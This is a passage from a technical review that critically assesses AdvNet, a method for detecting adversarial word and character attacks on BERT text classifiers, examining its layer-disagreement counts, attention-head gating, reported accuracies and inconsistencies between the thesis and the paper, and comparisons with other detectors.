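where pₗ(ŷₙ) is the probability that layer l's classifier gives to the final label. Suppose four classifiers disagree with the final label and the other seven give it a probability of 0.95. If the four each give the other class 0.52, D′ is 2.43. If they give it 0.95, D′ is 4.15. D is 4 both times.

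However, D′ also rises when the classifiers are unsure. If all 11 give the final label a probability of 0.52, D is 0 but D′ is 5.28, higher than in either case with four mismatches. An ambiguous clean text could easily produce probabilities like these. D doesn't change until a classifier's predicted label changes, and then a tiny change in probability adds a whole mismatch.

*Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification* (2022) compares every classifier with every other, including the last. For each pair it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared divergences, and the method flags the input if the score is above a threshold. Because the divergences are squared, a few large ones largely determine the score. In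 BERT-Base, the 12 classifiers would produce 132 comparisons, of which 110 would be between two layer classifiers and 22 would involve the last one. Weak early layers that disagree with each other could therefore raise the score even on clean text. The confusion score of Kaya and colleagues avoids this by comparing each layer's probabilities only with the final ones.

Any such score depends on how well the probabilities reflect the chance that a prediction is right, and networks often give wrong predictions a high probability. In one image network that Xiao and colleagues examined, 75% of the wrong predictions had a probability above 0.7. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a second small network at each layer to estimate whether that layer's prediction would match the final label. Its inputs include the layer's vector, the earlier layers' predictions, the top probability and the gap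 between the top two probabilities. The second network helped most in tasks with more than two classes, where the top probability alone predicted agreement with the final label less well.

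## The BERT detector that uses mismatch and switch counts

Biju and colleagues call their detector AdvNet. For each text, it finds the attention heads that support the final label, swaps which heads are kept and which are masked in the middle layers, and then counts mismatches and switches. A small classifier uses these counts and other measurements from the same procedure to label the text clean or attacked.

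### Finding the heads that support the final label

The complete network first assigns the text its final label. AdvNet then multiplies the output of each of BERT-Base's 144 attention heads by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. A gate of 1 leaves the head's output unchanged, and a gate of 0 masks the head. The network's weights stay frozen, so only the gates change.

For each text, Biju starts all the gates at 0.5. An optimiser then adjusts them for ten steps to raise the probability of the final label, using the same cross-entropy loss as fine-tuning. This stage doesn't require the true label. If someone has attacked the text, the final label is wrong, and the optimiser searches for heads that support the wrong label.

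The optimiser adjusts each gate g through an underlying number p:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(6(log(1 − p) − log p))) = p⁶ / (p⁶ + (1 − p)⁶)

Near the starting point, a small change in p changes the gate's value a lot. A p of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.5, but 0.55 gives 0.77 and 0.6 gives 0.92. Biju and colleagues describe this function as a version of the hard concrete distribution from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017). In the original, the gates are random, and stretching and clipping can make them exactly 0 or 1. AdvNet's gates are not random and end up at intermediate values, so AdvNet needs a threshold to decide which heads to keep.

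AdvNet keeps a head if its gate is at least 0.8 times the largest gate for that text. In one example from Biju's thesis, the gates finished between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. If the largest is 0.7, the threshold is 0.56, and AdvNet drops a head whose gate never moved from 0.5. If the largest were 0.6, the threshold would be 0.48 and AdvNet would keep the same head. The number of heads kept therefore depends partly on how far the gates move in ten steps.

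If no head in a layer reaches the threshold, AdvNet keeps the one with the largest gate so that information still flows through the layer. Replacing intermediate gates with zeros and ones can change the prediction, so AdvNet also checks that the reduced network predicts the final label. If it doesn't, AdvNet lowers the factor of 0.8 in steps of 0.2 until it does. For 98% of inputs, a factor of 0.8 or 0.6 was enough. The search always ends, because a factor of 0 would keep every head and restore the complete network.

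The result is the text's attention subnetwork, which usually contains 20 to 40 of the 144 heads. Other methods add a penalty to the loss to keep the number of heads low. Biju omits this penalty and picks the heads whose gates rise fastest, which he says takes fewer steps. These heads are enough to produce the final label, but they aren't necessarily the smallest such set or the heads that mattered most in the complete network.

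In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) had already trained a classifier to tell attacked images from clean ones by the gates of an image network. In BERT, the gates mostly reflect the final label. When Biju and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, attacked texts landed among clean texts with the same final label, and were only moderately separate from them. Attacked and clean texts separated better when they used all 144 gate values, but AdvNet also tests what happens when the subnetwork changes.

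### Exchanging heads in the middle layers

AdvNet creates the mutated subnetwork by masking every head it had kept in the middle third of the network and restoring every head it had masked there. In BERT-Base, this exchange affects four layers, but the published formula is ambiguous about which, because it puts layer 4 in both the exchanged and the unchanged group. The exchanged layers could be the fourth to the seventh or, if the numbering starts at zero, the fifth to the eighth.

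Biju and colleagues expect attacked texts to be less stable under this change, because an attack exploits one network's exact architecture and weights. Their evidence comes from a 2018 study of image networks, *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*. In it, Wang, Dong and colleagues made 500 copies of a network, inverted the activation of a few randomly chosen neurons in each, and measured how often the copies changed an image's label. On handwritten digits, with 1% of neurons altered, the copies changed the label of correctly classified clean images 1.3% of the time. For attacked images, the average ranged from 12% to 51%, depending on the attack.

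Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute this to how close attacked images lie to the boundary between two classes. Attacks are usually designed to change an input as little as possible, so the result tends to land just across the boundary. Altering the network shifts the boundary slightly, which can put the image back on its original side. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so the same explanation should apply to the texts it produces. It should apply less well to an attack that continues until the network gives the wrong class a high probability.

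However, AdvNet's change is much larger than the ones in that study. Wang, Dong and colleagues altered at most 5% of neurons in the comparison above, and discarded any copy with less than 90% of the original's accuracy. AdvNet changes the state of all 48 heads in the middle four layers, a third of the total. Suppose a subnetwork keeps 30 heads, ten of them in those layers. The exchange masks these ten and restores the other 38, so the mutated subnetwork has 58 heads, nearly twice as many as before. Its middle layers use only heads that the optimiser had not selected. The image study therefore supports the general idea, but not this particular change.

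AdvNet also makes only one mutated subnetwork per text, whereas Wang, Dong and colleagues measured how often the label changed across many mutated copies. Their best mutation method needed an average of 74 copies to decide whether an image of a digit had been manipulated, and 86 for a small colour photograph. Using a single copy takes far less computation, but it only reveals whether the label changed in that copy and how confident the new prediction is.

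Biju chose the middle layers because earlier studies of BERT had found that they capture syntax, while lower layers handle phrases and the last few are specialized for the task. In his analysis of film reviews, more than 30% of the heads in the middle layers gave much of their attention to the altered words. He argues that these are most of the heads responsible for a wrong label, so masking them should weaken the attack. Biju and colleagues also tried exchanging heads in the first or last layers, but this had little effect on predictions for clean or attacked texts.

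Biju illustrates the procedure with a favourable film review and an attacked copy that misspells "astounding" as "astuonding" and "locales" as "lcoales". The prediction for the clean review stays positive after the exchange. For the attacked copy, the attention subnetwork predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.981, but the mutated subnetwork predicts "positive", the correct class.

### Reading the layers of the mutated subnetwork

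AdvNet runs the text through the mutated subnetwork and applies the 11 layer classifiers to the resulting vectors. The published mismatch and switch counts therefore come from the mutated subnetwork, although the classifiers were trained on the complete network with all 144 heads active. AdvNet compares the classifiers' predictions with the complete network's final label.

A mismatch in AdvNet doesn't show that the same layer of the complete network disagreed with the final label. The layer classifier may have changed its prediction because of the exchange, or because it received a kind of vector it wasn't trained on. Even the layers below the exchange differ from those of the complete network, because most of their heads are masked. Clean texts could therefore have more mismatches in the mutated subnetwork than in the complete network.

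Biju accepts this because he expects the damage to be uneven. If clean texts are stable, each layer should still carry roughly the same information as before, and its classifier should usually predict the final label. For an attacked text, he expects some layers to carry substantially different information and pass it on to the layers above, which would produce more mismatches and switches.

He also tested the simpler version, which reads the layer classifiers from the complete network. That version relies on attacks targeting the last layer, not on differences in stability. The two versions performed about equally well, though the mutated subnetwork did slightly better in the full detector.

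### The 161 numbers and the classifier that reads them

For BERT-Base, AdvNet describes each text with 161 numbers.

| Group | Numbers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | 144 | One value per attention head after the ten steps |
| Output of the mutated subnetwork | 4 | Its predicted class, its confidence, the final label, and whether the two labels match |
| Layer predictions in the mutated subnetwork | 13 | Eleven labels, the match count A and the switch count S |

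The gate values are taken before thresholding, so they preserve how strongly each head supported the label. Biju and colleagues use the underlying p, while Biju's thesis uses g, but either can be calculated from the other. Only 13 of the 161 numbers come from the layer classifiers, so AdvNet's overall accuracy does not measure how well layer disagreement works by itself.

The classifier that takes these numbers as input is a small convolutional network. Its first two layers slide a window of three numbers along the list, producing 32 and then 16 sets of outputs. Two fully connected layers, with 32 and 16 units, combine information from the whole list, and a final layer gives the probabilities of "clean" and "attacked". Without pooling between the layers, the network has a little over 80,000 weights, nearly all of them connecting the convolutional outputs to the first fully connected layer.

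Biju argues that the convolutional layers pick up local relations, such as those between gates in the same BERT layer, and that the fully connected layers pick up relations across the list. On film reviews, AdvNet's classifier beat nine standard alternatives given the same features, including logistic regression and a random forest. The argument about local relations is more convincing for the layer predictions than for the gates. The layer labels have a meaningful order, and a window of three can detect a switch directly. The order of heads within a BERT layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 3 to resemble head 4 more than head 9.

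### Training on attacked texts

AdvNet needs training texts labelled as clean or attacked. For each task, Biju and colleagues ran their 11 attacks against the fine-tuned BERT and kept the altered texts that fooled it. This gave them between 307 and 1,262 attacked texts per task, of which they used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. A new task needs a new set of attacked texts as well as new layer classifiers. An operator who uses only the mismatch count can set an alarm threshold without attacked texts.

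The clean examples are test texts that BERT classified correctly, so AdvNet never learns from BERT's ordinary mistakes. Wang, Dong and colleagues found that clean images the network misclassified were, like attacked images, sensitive to alterations in the network. When 0.7% of neurons were altered, the labels of misclassified colour photographs changed 40% of the time, compared with 7% for correctly classified ones and 28% to 56% for attacked ones. If BERT behaves similarly, AdvNet may mistake some of BERT's ordinary errors for attacks.

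Attacked texts take a lot of computation to produce, so Biju and colleagues enlarge the training set by mixing feature vectors. The method comes from *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019), which pastes patches of one training image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. AdvNet's version cuts the 161-number vectors at random points and joins segments from different texts, keeping every number in its original position. The new vector's label is the share of its numbers that came from attacked texts. If the first 100 numbers come from an attacked text and the other 61 from a clean one, the label is 100/161, or about 62% attacked.

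This rule treats every number as equally informative. A list that combines the 13 layer predictions of an attacked text with the other 148 numbers of a clean one counts as only 8% attacked, however many mismatches and switches it contains. If only the gates come from the attacked text, the list counts as 89% attacked. Mixing may therefore teach the classifier to rely more on the gates than on the layer predictions. It can also create impossible combinations, such as gates that support "positive" with a final label of "negative". Even so, Biju and colleagues found that mixing improved detection.

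### Cost compared with plain layer classifiers

Plain layer classifiers need only one run of the complete network. AdvNet follows that run with ten optimisation steps, at least one check that the attention subnetwork still gives the final label, and a run of the mutated subnetwork.

Each optimisation step requires a forward run through the network and a backward run to work out how to change the gates. With the weights frozen, the backward run takes about as much computation as the forward one, so the ten steps are equivalent to about 20 ordinary runs and the whole procedure to about 23. Plain layer classifiers add almost no computation to a single run. AdvNet's small classifier adds little to its total.

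The ten steps must also run one after another, which delays the answer even on hardware that can process many texts at once. Biju and colleagues acknowledge that detection adds computation to inference and leave system designers to weigh this against security. An operator could reduce the average computation by calculating the plain counts for every text and running AdvNet only on those with high counts, but this would miss any attack that left the complete network's layers in agreement.

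## How well the counts separate attacked from clean text

The mismatch and switch counts separate attacked from clean text only slightly better than chance. In the tests by Biju and colleagues, AdvNet's classifier labeled about 60% of texts correctly when it had only the layer predictions and the two counts, where guessing would give about 50%. With all 161 numbers it labeled 83% correctly, and the gate values account for most of that.

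### The test data

The study covers ten datasets. Four consist of single texts and six of pairs of texts.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Attacked texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of short film reviews | 2 | 739 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of long film reviews | 2 | 321 |
| Yelp | Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 2 | 589 |
| AG News | Topic of news items | 4 | 829 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 2 | 712 |
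| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 2 | 307 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2 | 541 |
| SNLI | Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? | 3 | 1,262 |
| MNLI | The same, on more varied texts | 3 | 548 |
| QNLI | Does a passage contain the answer to a question? | 2 | 395 |

Biju and colleagues give the total number of attacked texts as 5,686, but their counts for the ten datasets add up to 6,243.

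BERT classified all the clean texts correctly and all the attacked texts incorrectly. A detector could therefore score 100% by recognizing BERT's errors, even if it couldn't detect tampering. The results can't show whether AdvNet detects tampering or BERT's errors.

The way Biju and colleagues split the data may also have helped their detector, AdvNet. A single original can yield up to 11 attacked versions, and they describe no step that keeps versions of the same text together when dividing the data into training and test sets. If some versions ended up in training and others in testing, AdvNet could gain accuracy by recognizing texts it had already seen. In *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) avoided a related problem. They divided the test texts into two groups, attacked one and drew the clean examples from the other, so no clean text appears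 beside its own attacked copy.

Colombo and colleagues also repeated each test with ten random choices of clean texts. On IMDb, the false positive rate for some attacks varied by more than 30 percentage points between choices. Biju and colleagues report one figure per dataset, without a measure of its variation. Some of their test sets are also small. In Biju's thesis, IMDb has 274 attacked texts and as many clean ones. The test set is a fifth of these, about 110 texts, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of almost five percentage points.

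The thesis covers eight of the ten datasets, all except QQP and QNLI. Two of its attacks use a language model to choose replacement words. In their place, the later paper uses TextFooler and PWWS, both of which substitute synonyms. Yet AdvNet's accuracy is identical to two decimal places on seven of the eight shared datasets, even though five of those seven have different numbers of attacked texts. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The paper probably reuses many of the thesis results, which would then come from a slightly different set of attacks than the one the paper describes.

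### The raw counts

On average across the datasets, 52.5% of attacked texts had more than two mismatches, compared with 23.1% of clean texts. These counts come from the mutated subnetwork. A rule that raised an alarm at three or more mismatches would have a balanced accuracy of

(52.5% + 76.9%) / 2 = 64.7%

It would miss nearly half the attacks and flag almost a quarter of the clean texts, even though BERT classifies all of those clean texts correctly.

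Biju and colleagues give no AUROC for the mismatch count and no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. The two percentages they give, both at one threshold, are compatible with any AUROC from 0.40 to 0.89, depending on how attacked and clean texts are ordered within each side of the threshold. If all the texts on each side had the same mismatch count, the AUROC would be 0.647, the same as the balanced accuracy.

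A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Colombo and colleagues built a detector that measures how far a text's last-layer vector lies from those of the training texts in the predicted class. It had an average AUROC of 0.920 on BERT, but when set to catch 90% of attacks, it also flagged 32.1% of clean texts.

The thesis and the paper give opposite descriptions of a plot of mismatches by layer on SST-2. Biju writes in the thesis that clean texts have more mismatches than attacked ones at most layers. In the paper, Biju and colleagues write that clean texts agree with the final label more often at most layers, with the largest differences at the last few. The averages above, which appear in both documents, fit the paper's description, so the sentence in the thesis is probably a mistake.

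Biju and colleagues report, for each dataset, the share of texts with more than one switch. The last column below is the balanced accuracy of a rule that flags any text with two or more switches.

| Dataset | Clean texts with more than one switch | Attacked texts with more than one switch | Balanced accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 11.6% | 41.0% | 64.7% |
| MNLI | 24.3% | 42.5% | 59.1% |
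| SST-2 | 37.9% | 54.8% | 58.5% |
| AG News | 3.2% | 17.0% | 56.9% |
| RTE | 44.2% | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| IMDb | 0.16% | 1.45% | 50.6% |
| QQP | 6.2% | 6.8% | 50.3% |
| Yelp | 0.83% | 1.08% | 50.1% |
| MRPC | 10.3% | 8.77% | 49.2% |
| QNLI | 13.8% | 11.1% | 48.7% |

The rule averages about 54%, much weaker than the mismatch rule. On half the datasets it is within about 1.5 points of chance. On MRPC and QNLI, clean texts switch more often than attacked ones, but the gaps are only 1.5 and 2.7 points, which could be chance in samples of this size. It's safer to conclude that switches carry no information on these two tasks than that attacks reduce switching.

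The layers rarely switch predictions on long reviews, whether or not the text was attacked. In the thesis data, they do so on about four attacked IMDb texts (1.45%) and five attacked Yelp texts (1.08%). An alarm that depends on repeated switching would almost never go off on such reviews.

The three tasks with more than two classes (SNLI, MNLI and AG News) average 60.2%, and the seven with two classes average 51.5%. This may be because, with two classes, a prediction can only switch twice by returning to the class it started from, while with three or more it can also pass through another class on its way to the final one. The evidence for this is weak, though, because there are only ten datasets and they differ in many other ways.

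The rates on clean text also range from 0.16% on IMDb to 44.2% on RTE, so a threshold that works for one task could be useless for another.

### The layer predictions beside the other features

Biju and colleagues also trained AdvNet's classifier on one group of features at a time. The table shows its accuracy on each dataset.

| Dataset | Layer predictions and counts (13 numbers) | Output of the mutated subnetwork (4 numbers) | Gates (144 numbers) | All 161 numbers |
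|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 64.8% | 74.1% | 82.9% | 90.7% |
| IMDb | 55.5% | 60.0% | 74.5% | 81.2% |
| Yelp | 66.0% | 62.1% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| AG News | 57.1% | 76.4% | 83.1% | 91.8% |
| MRPC | 59.4% | 68.8% | 76.4% | 84.6% |
| QQP | 62.6% | 61.6% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
| RTE | 56.7% | 60.9% | 74.4% | 80.4% |
| SNLI | 58.8% | 57.9% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| MNLI | 60.0% | 51.3% | 67.0% | 72.6% |
| QNLI | 59.4% | 55.7% | 79.7% | 86.1% |
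| Average | 60.0% | 62.9% | 76.5% | 83.3% |

The layer predictions separate attacked from clean text better than chance on every dataset. They do much worse than the gates on all datasets except QQP and MNLI, where the gates do poorly.

The 60.0% probably understates how well the counts can separate attacked from clean text. The 13 numbers include the match count, so a classifier that only raised an alarm at three or more mismatches should have averaged about 64.7%. On SNLI, the two-switch rule reaches 64.7%, while the trained classifier reached 58.8%. The comparison isn't exact, because the trained classifier's scores come from a small held-out test set and the raw percentages apparently don't. But AdvNet's convolutional network had only a few hundred to a couple of thousand examples per task, and it may not have learned a good threshold. A plain threshold on the mismatch count could do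 as well or better.

One of the SNLI figures is suspect. According to Biju and colleagues, exchanging the heads changed the label of 96.0% of attacked SNLI texts and only 2.83% of clean ones. One of the four output numbers flags this change, so a rule that used only the flag would have a balanced accuracy of 96.6%. Yet the classifier scored 57.9% with the four numbers and 82.5% with all 161. Either the training went badly wrong or one of these figures is an error. The switch rates come from the same table as the 96.0%, and switches look most useful on SNLI, so the SNLI result is less secure than the others.

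On six of the remaining nine datasets, the exchange changed the labels of attacked texts more often than those of clean texts, most clearly on SST-2 (34.2% against 12.3%). On the other three, RTE, QQP and QNLI, it changed the labels of clean texts more often. AdvNet's premise that attacked texts are less stable than clean ones therefore holds on some tasks but not others.

AdvNet as a whole averages 87.8% on single texts and 80.2% on pairs. Biju and colleagues suggest that attention heads have more distinct roles in simple tasks, which would make the gates more consistent from text to text. The layer predictions do about equally well on both, at 60.8% on single texts and 59.5% on pairs.

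Model size had a larger effect. With BERT-Small, which has about 25 million weights, AdvNet averaged 73.6%, almost ten points less than with BERT-Base. A smaller BERT has fewer gates as well as fewer layer classifiers, so we can't tell from this result how the counts themselves would change in a larger model.

### Layer classifiers on the complete network

In his thesis, Biju tested the simpler version, with layer predictions from the complete network, on seven datasets (the eight above without AG News).

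Used alone, these layer predictions and their counts gave accuracies between 56.4% (RTE) and 66.0% (Yelp). The next table gives averages for each combination of features over the seven datasets, calculated from his results.

| Other features in the detector | No layer predictions | Layer predictions from the complete network | Layer predictions from the mutated subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.4% | 60.1% |
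| Output of the mutated subnetwork | 62.2% | 64.4% | 64.5% |
| Gates | 76.6% | 76.5% | 79.3% |
| Gates and output | 77.4% | 81.9% | 82.8% |

The two versions differ most when the detector already has the gates but not the output. Adding layer predictions from the complete network then lowers average accuracy by 0.1 points, while adding those from the mutated subnetwork raises it by 2.7. The mutated version improves accuracy on six of the seven datasets. The complete version improves it on four and lowers it by about three points on both SST-2 and SNLI.

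One possible explanation is that the gates and the plain layer predictions overlap, since both reflect how the unaltered network handles the text. The mutated subnetwork adds information the gates lack about how it responds to a disturbance. However, each average comes from about 1,650 test texts and has a standard error of about one point, so the 2.8-point difference between the two versions is suggestive at best.

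In the bottom row, adding either version of the layer predictions to the gates and output appears to raise accuracy by about five points. But the detectors with all three groups also trained on mixed feature vectors, which AdvNet uses to enlarge its training set, and Biju doesn't make clear whether the detectors with fewer groups did too. If the detector with gates and output trained without mixing, it should be compared with full detectors that also trained without mixing. In the thesis, these average 77.7% with the mutated version and 76.7% with the complete one, against 77.4% without any layer predictions. The counts might therefore add about five points to the full detector, or nothing.

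The thesis and the paper have opposite labels on two rows of results, one for the full detector without mixing and the other for the full detector with gates rounded to 0 or 1. If the paper's labels are correct, the full detector averaged 75.9% without mixing on these seven datasets, which makes the case for the layer predictions slightly weaker still.

Biju argues that the layer predictions catch attacks that the other features miss. On four datasets, the mutated subnetwork's output beats its layer predictions when each is used alone, but combining the gates with the layer predictions works better than combining them with the output. On MRPC, for example, the gates reach 82.1% with the layer predictions and 74.4% with the output. This supports using the mutated subnetwork's layer predictions alongside the gates. The result doesn't extend to the complete network, whose layer predictions gave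 76.2% with the gates on MRPC, no better than the gates alone.

### Other detectors

Biju and colleagues compared AdvNet with four alternatives:

- FGWS replaces rare words with more frequent synonyms and raises an alarm if the classifier's confidence changes by more than a threshold. It averaged 72.5%.
- NWS does the same with randomly chosen replacements for words outside the vocabulary, and averaged 68.2%.
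- DISP uses a second BERT to judge whether each token has been altered. It averaged 68.8%.
- FreeLB is a training method that makes the classifier itself more robust. It averaged 73.2%.

AdvNet beat the best of the four other methods on every dataset, by between 1.3 points (IMDb) and 16.2 points (AG News). The average margin calculated from the table is 8.2 points, though the reported average is 7.45. The layer predictions alone did worse than all four methods on nine of the ten datasets. On MNLI, they beat three of the four and scored slightly below FGWS.

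AdvNet had an advantage because it was trained on examples of the same 11 attacks used in the test. FGWS looks for substituted words, so it finds little evidence of attacks that delete or reorder words.

The alternatives also did much better in the thesis than in the paper. On Yelp, FGWS beat AdvNet in the thesis, 89.2% to 87.7%. In the paper, FGWS has 78.4% and DISP is 13 points lower than in the thesis, but AdvNet still has 87.7%. The change of attacks might explain the lower scores, but then AdvNet's score should have changed too. If Biju and colleagues retested the alternatives on the new attacks and kept AdvNet's old results, the margins in the paper compare scores from different attacks.

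A brief search found no independent replication of AdvNet since 2022. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own detector with six existing ones on BERT, but AdvNet is not among them. The paper tests four word-substitution attacks on three datasets and reports AUROC and the detection rate at a 10% false-alarm rate, neither of which is available for AdvNet.

Zhu and colleagues' detector uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot tokens that another model has replaced, to find the five most suspicious tokens in a text. It then masks them and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes, without using the classifier's internal activations.

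Both studies use the TextFooler and PWWS attacks and the AG News, IMDb and Yelp datasets, so a rough comparison is possible. The figures for the other two detectors are balanced accuracies at a 10% false alarm rate, calculated from their detection rates.

| Attack and dataset | AdvNet | Last-layer detector of Yoo and colleagues | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, AG News | 84% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
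| TextFooler, IMDb | 81% | 93.3% | 94.3% |
| TextFooler, Yelp | 95% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| PWWS, AG News | 83% | 89.9% | 94.1% |
| PWWS, IMDb | 82% | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| PWWS, Yelp | 80% | 86.9% | 93.8% |

AdvNet does worse than the last-layer detector in five of the six cases, although that detector needs only one run of the network and no attacked texts for training. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two studies used different attacked texts, and AdvNet's figures may rest on only a dozen or so attacked texts each. AdvNet also had to detect character changes, deletions and reordering, which Zhu and colleagues left out. Still, on the attacks that both studies cover, there is no sign that AdvNet's more elaborate analysis of the network's internals improves detection.

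### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

AdvNet detects some attacks better than others. These are averages over the ten datasets.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with others that have similar vectors | 88.1% | 72–96% |
| Character substitution | 85.9% | 78–94% |
| Synonyms | 85.6% | 72–95% |
| Antonyms | 85.1% | 75–96% |
| Character reordering | 83.6% | 76–92% |
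| Character insertion | 83.3% | 65–96% |
| Word reordering | 81.9% | 75–94% |
| TextFooler | 80.6% | 73–95% |
| Character deletion | 80.6% | 75–88% |
| PWWS | 80.1% | 76–84% |
| Word deletion | 75.5% | 61–88% |

Word deletion is the hardest attack to detect. TextFooler and PWWS, which select both the words to change and the order of the changes, are also among the harder ones. The good result on antonym swaps is hard to assess because some of the swaps may change the correct label.

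The wide ranges mean little because each combination of attack and dataset has only about 11 attacked texts in the test set, if the attacks contributed equally. In the thesis, Biju found word-level attacks easier to detect than character-level ones and explained this by their larger effect on the gates. In the paper's figures, the rates are similar, at 82.4% for word-level attacks and 83.4% for character-level. All these results are for the full detector, so they don't show which attacks the mismatch and switch counts alone would detect.

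A detector also has to detect attacks that it wasn't trained on. Biju and colleagues trained AdvNet on only some of the 11 attack types, then tested it first on the rest and then on all 11.

| Share of attack types in training | Accuracy on unseen types | Accuracy on all types |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 61.5% | 60.7% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| 75% | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| 100% | – | 83.3% |

When trained on a quarter of the attack types, AdvNet is not much better than the layer predictions alone. Biju and colleagues still conclude that it transfers well. It does about as well on unseen types as on all types together, so they attribute most of the drop in performance to the smaller number of training examples.

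The variety of attacks in training seems to matter, not just the number of examples. When Biju and colleagues trained AdvNet on only 40% of the examples but kept all 11 attack types, it still beat the four alternatives on most datasets. When they trained it on half the types, which should leave more than 40% of the examples, it beat the best alternative on only two of the ten datasets. They also write that AdvNet, trained on 75% of the types, outperforms existing methods on unseen types for most datasets, but in their tables it beats the best alternative on five of ten.

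The unseen attack types often closely resemble ones in the training set, since synonym swaps, similar-vector swaps, PWWS and TextFooler all replace words with near-equivalents. Also, none of the 11 attacks was designed to evade the detector. Detectors tested only on fixed attacks often do much worse against attackers who know about them, as *RedHerring Attack* (2025) found for FGWS and one other text detector.

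## Where in the network an attack changes the prediction

Mismatch counts can reveal an attack only if some layer classifiers still predict the original class after the final label has changed. This happens when the attack changes the prediction only in the later layers. If it takes effect at the first layer, every layer classifier is likely to make the same mistake as the complete network, and the count stays low. Tests on image networks mostly suggest that the prediction changes in the later layers. There are fewer tests on text classifiers, and their results conflict.

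### How the depth of the change affects the counts

If an attack on a two-class BERT takes effect at layer k, the layers below k still encode the original class and the layers from k upwards encode the wrong one. With perfect layer classifiers, the mismatch count D would be k − 1, and the switch count S would be 1, or 0 if k is 1 or 12.

Real layer classifiers are less reliable, especially near the bottom. Suppose layer l's classifier predicts the class its layer holds with probability aₗ, and take aₗ from the invented agreement rates used earlier, which rise from 55% at layer 1 to 98% at layer 11. On attacked text, a classifier below layer k then disagrees with the final label with probability aₗ, compared with 1 − aₗ on clean text. Each layer below k therefore adds 2aₗ − 1 to the average D, which is 0.10 at layer 1, 0.50 at layer 5 and 0.96 at layer 11.

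| First layer with the wrong class | D, perfect classifiers | S, perfect classifiers | Average D, realistic classifiers | Average S, realistic classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean text) | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 3.83 | 3.28 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 5.93 | 3.67 |
| 12 | 11 | 0 | 8.67 | 2.98 |

The averages for S assume that the classifiers' errors are independent. A change at layer 1 leaves both counts the same as on clean text. A change at layer 4 raises the average D by only 0.6, which would be hard to notice because D varies by more than that among clean texts. Changes from about layer 9 onward raise D enough to be useful for detection.

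S barely changes at any depth, because a single change of class adds at most one switch. If attacks work this way, an operator should rely on D and expect it to miss changes in early layers. Frequent switching would suggest another cause, such as an attack that leaves two classes with similar scores at several layers.

Some attacks on BERT seem to take effect before the last layer. If they all took effect at the last layer, almost every attacked text would have more than two mismatches, but only about half did in the main BERT study. However, those counts come from the mutated subnetwork, not the complete network.

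### Small changes to images, whole words in texts

The idea that the change comes late fits images better than text. An image attack is typically allowed to change each pixel only slightly, often by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, so the attacked image is almost identical to the original when it enters the network. By the last layer, the two must differ enough to get different labels.

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, turn this into a conjecture. Write aᵢ(x) for the output of layer i on input x, and x′ for the attacked version of x. They conjecture that

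‖a₁(x′) − a₁(x)‖ < ‖aₙ(x′) − aₙ(x)‖

where ‖…‖ is the largest difference in any single number. The attacker keeps the input change small and tries to make the output change large, so the difference should be greater at the last layer than at the first. This is a plausibility argument, since distances at different layers are on different scales. Mumcu and Yilmaz therefore also measured the change relative to the size of each layer's output, on one image network under one attack, and found the same pattern.

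Their argument depends on the input change being small, which isn't true when an attacker replaces a word. The new token's vector differs from the old one's even before the first layer. A near-synonym may have a similar vector, but a misspelling can split a familiar word into several tokens and shift the position of every token after it.

The layer classifiers take the vector at the classification token as input. Before the first layer, this vector is the same for every text, because it encodes only the special token and its position. It can come to differ between texts only as attention heads bring in information from the other tokens. A replaced word could therefore change the vector at its own position immediately but affect the classification token only in much later layers. If so, the layer classifiers' predictions would still change late, but only in the layers where the classification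 token already holds enough information to predict the original class.

An attacked text can keep most of the evidence for its true class. In an example from *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025), a toxicity classifier correctly flagged a comment that someone's observations "are consistent with those of most imbeciles." Replacing "observations" with "terms" made the label non-toxic, although the insult was still there. Furniturewala and Zubiaga didn't measure the intermediate predictions for this comment, so it's unclear whether any early layer still favoured "toxic".

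### Growth between the layers of image networks

The most direct measurements of where an image attack takes effect come from Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*. They ran clean images and altered copies through a network and calculated how far apart each pair was at every layer:

dₖ = ‖zₖ(x′) − zₖ(x)‖² / mₖ

Here zₖ is the output of layer k and mₖ is the number of values in it. The growth from one layer to the next is dₖ₊₁ / dₖ, with a small constant added to the denominator. For comparison, they measured growth under harmless changes (random cropping, mirroring and random noise). They called growth abnormal if it was more than three standard deviations above the average for harmless changes at that step.

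Yun and colleagues tested four networks on each of three image datasets. On average, 87.5% of attacked images had abnormal growth in at least one step, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. The largest step accounted for 70.2% of the total growth in attacked images. They conclude that attacks tend to cause a few large shifts rather than steady growth throughout the network.

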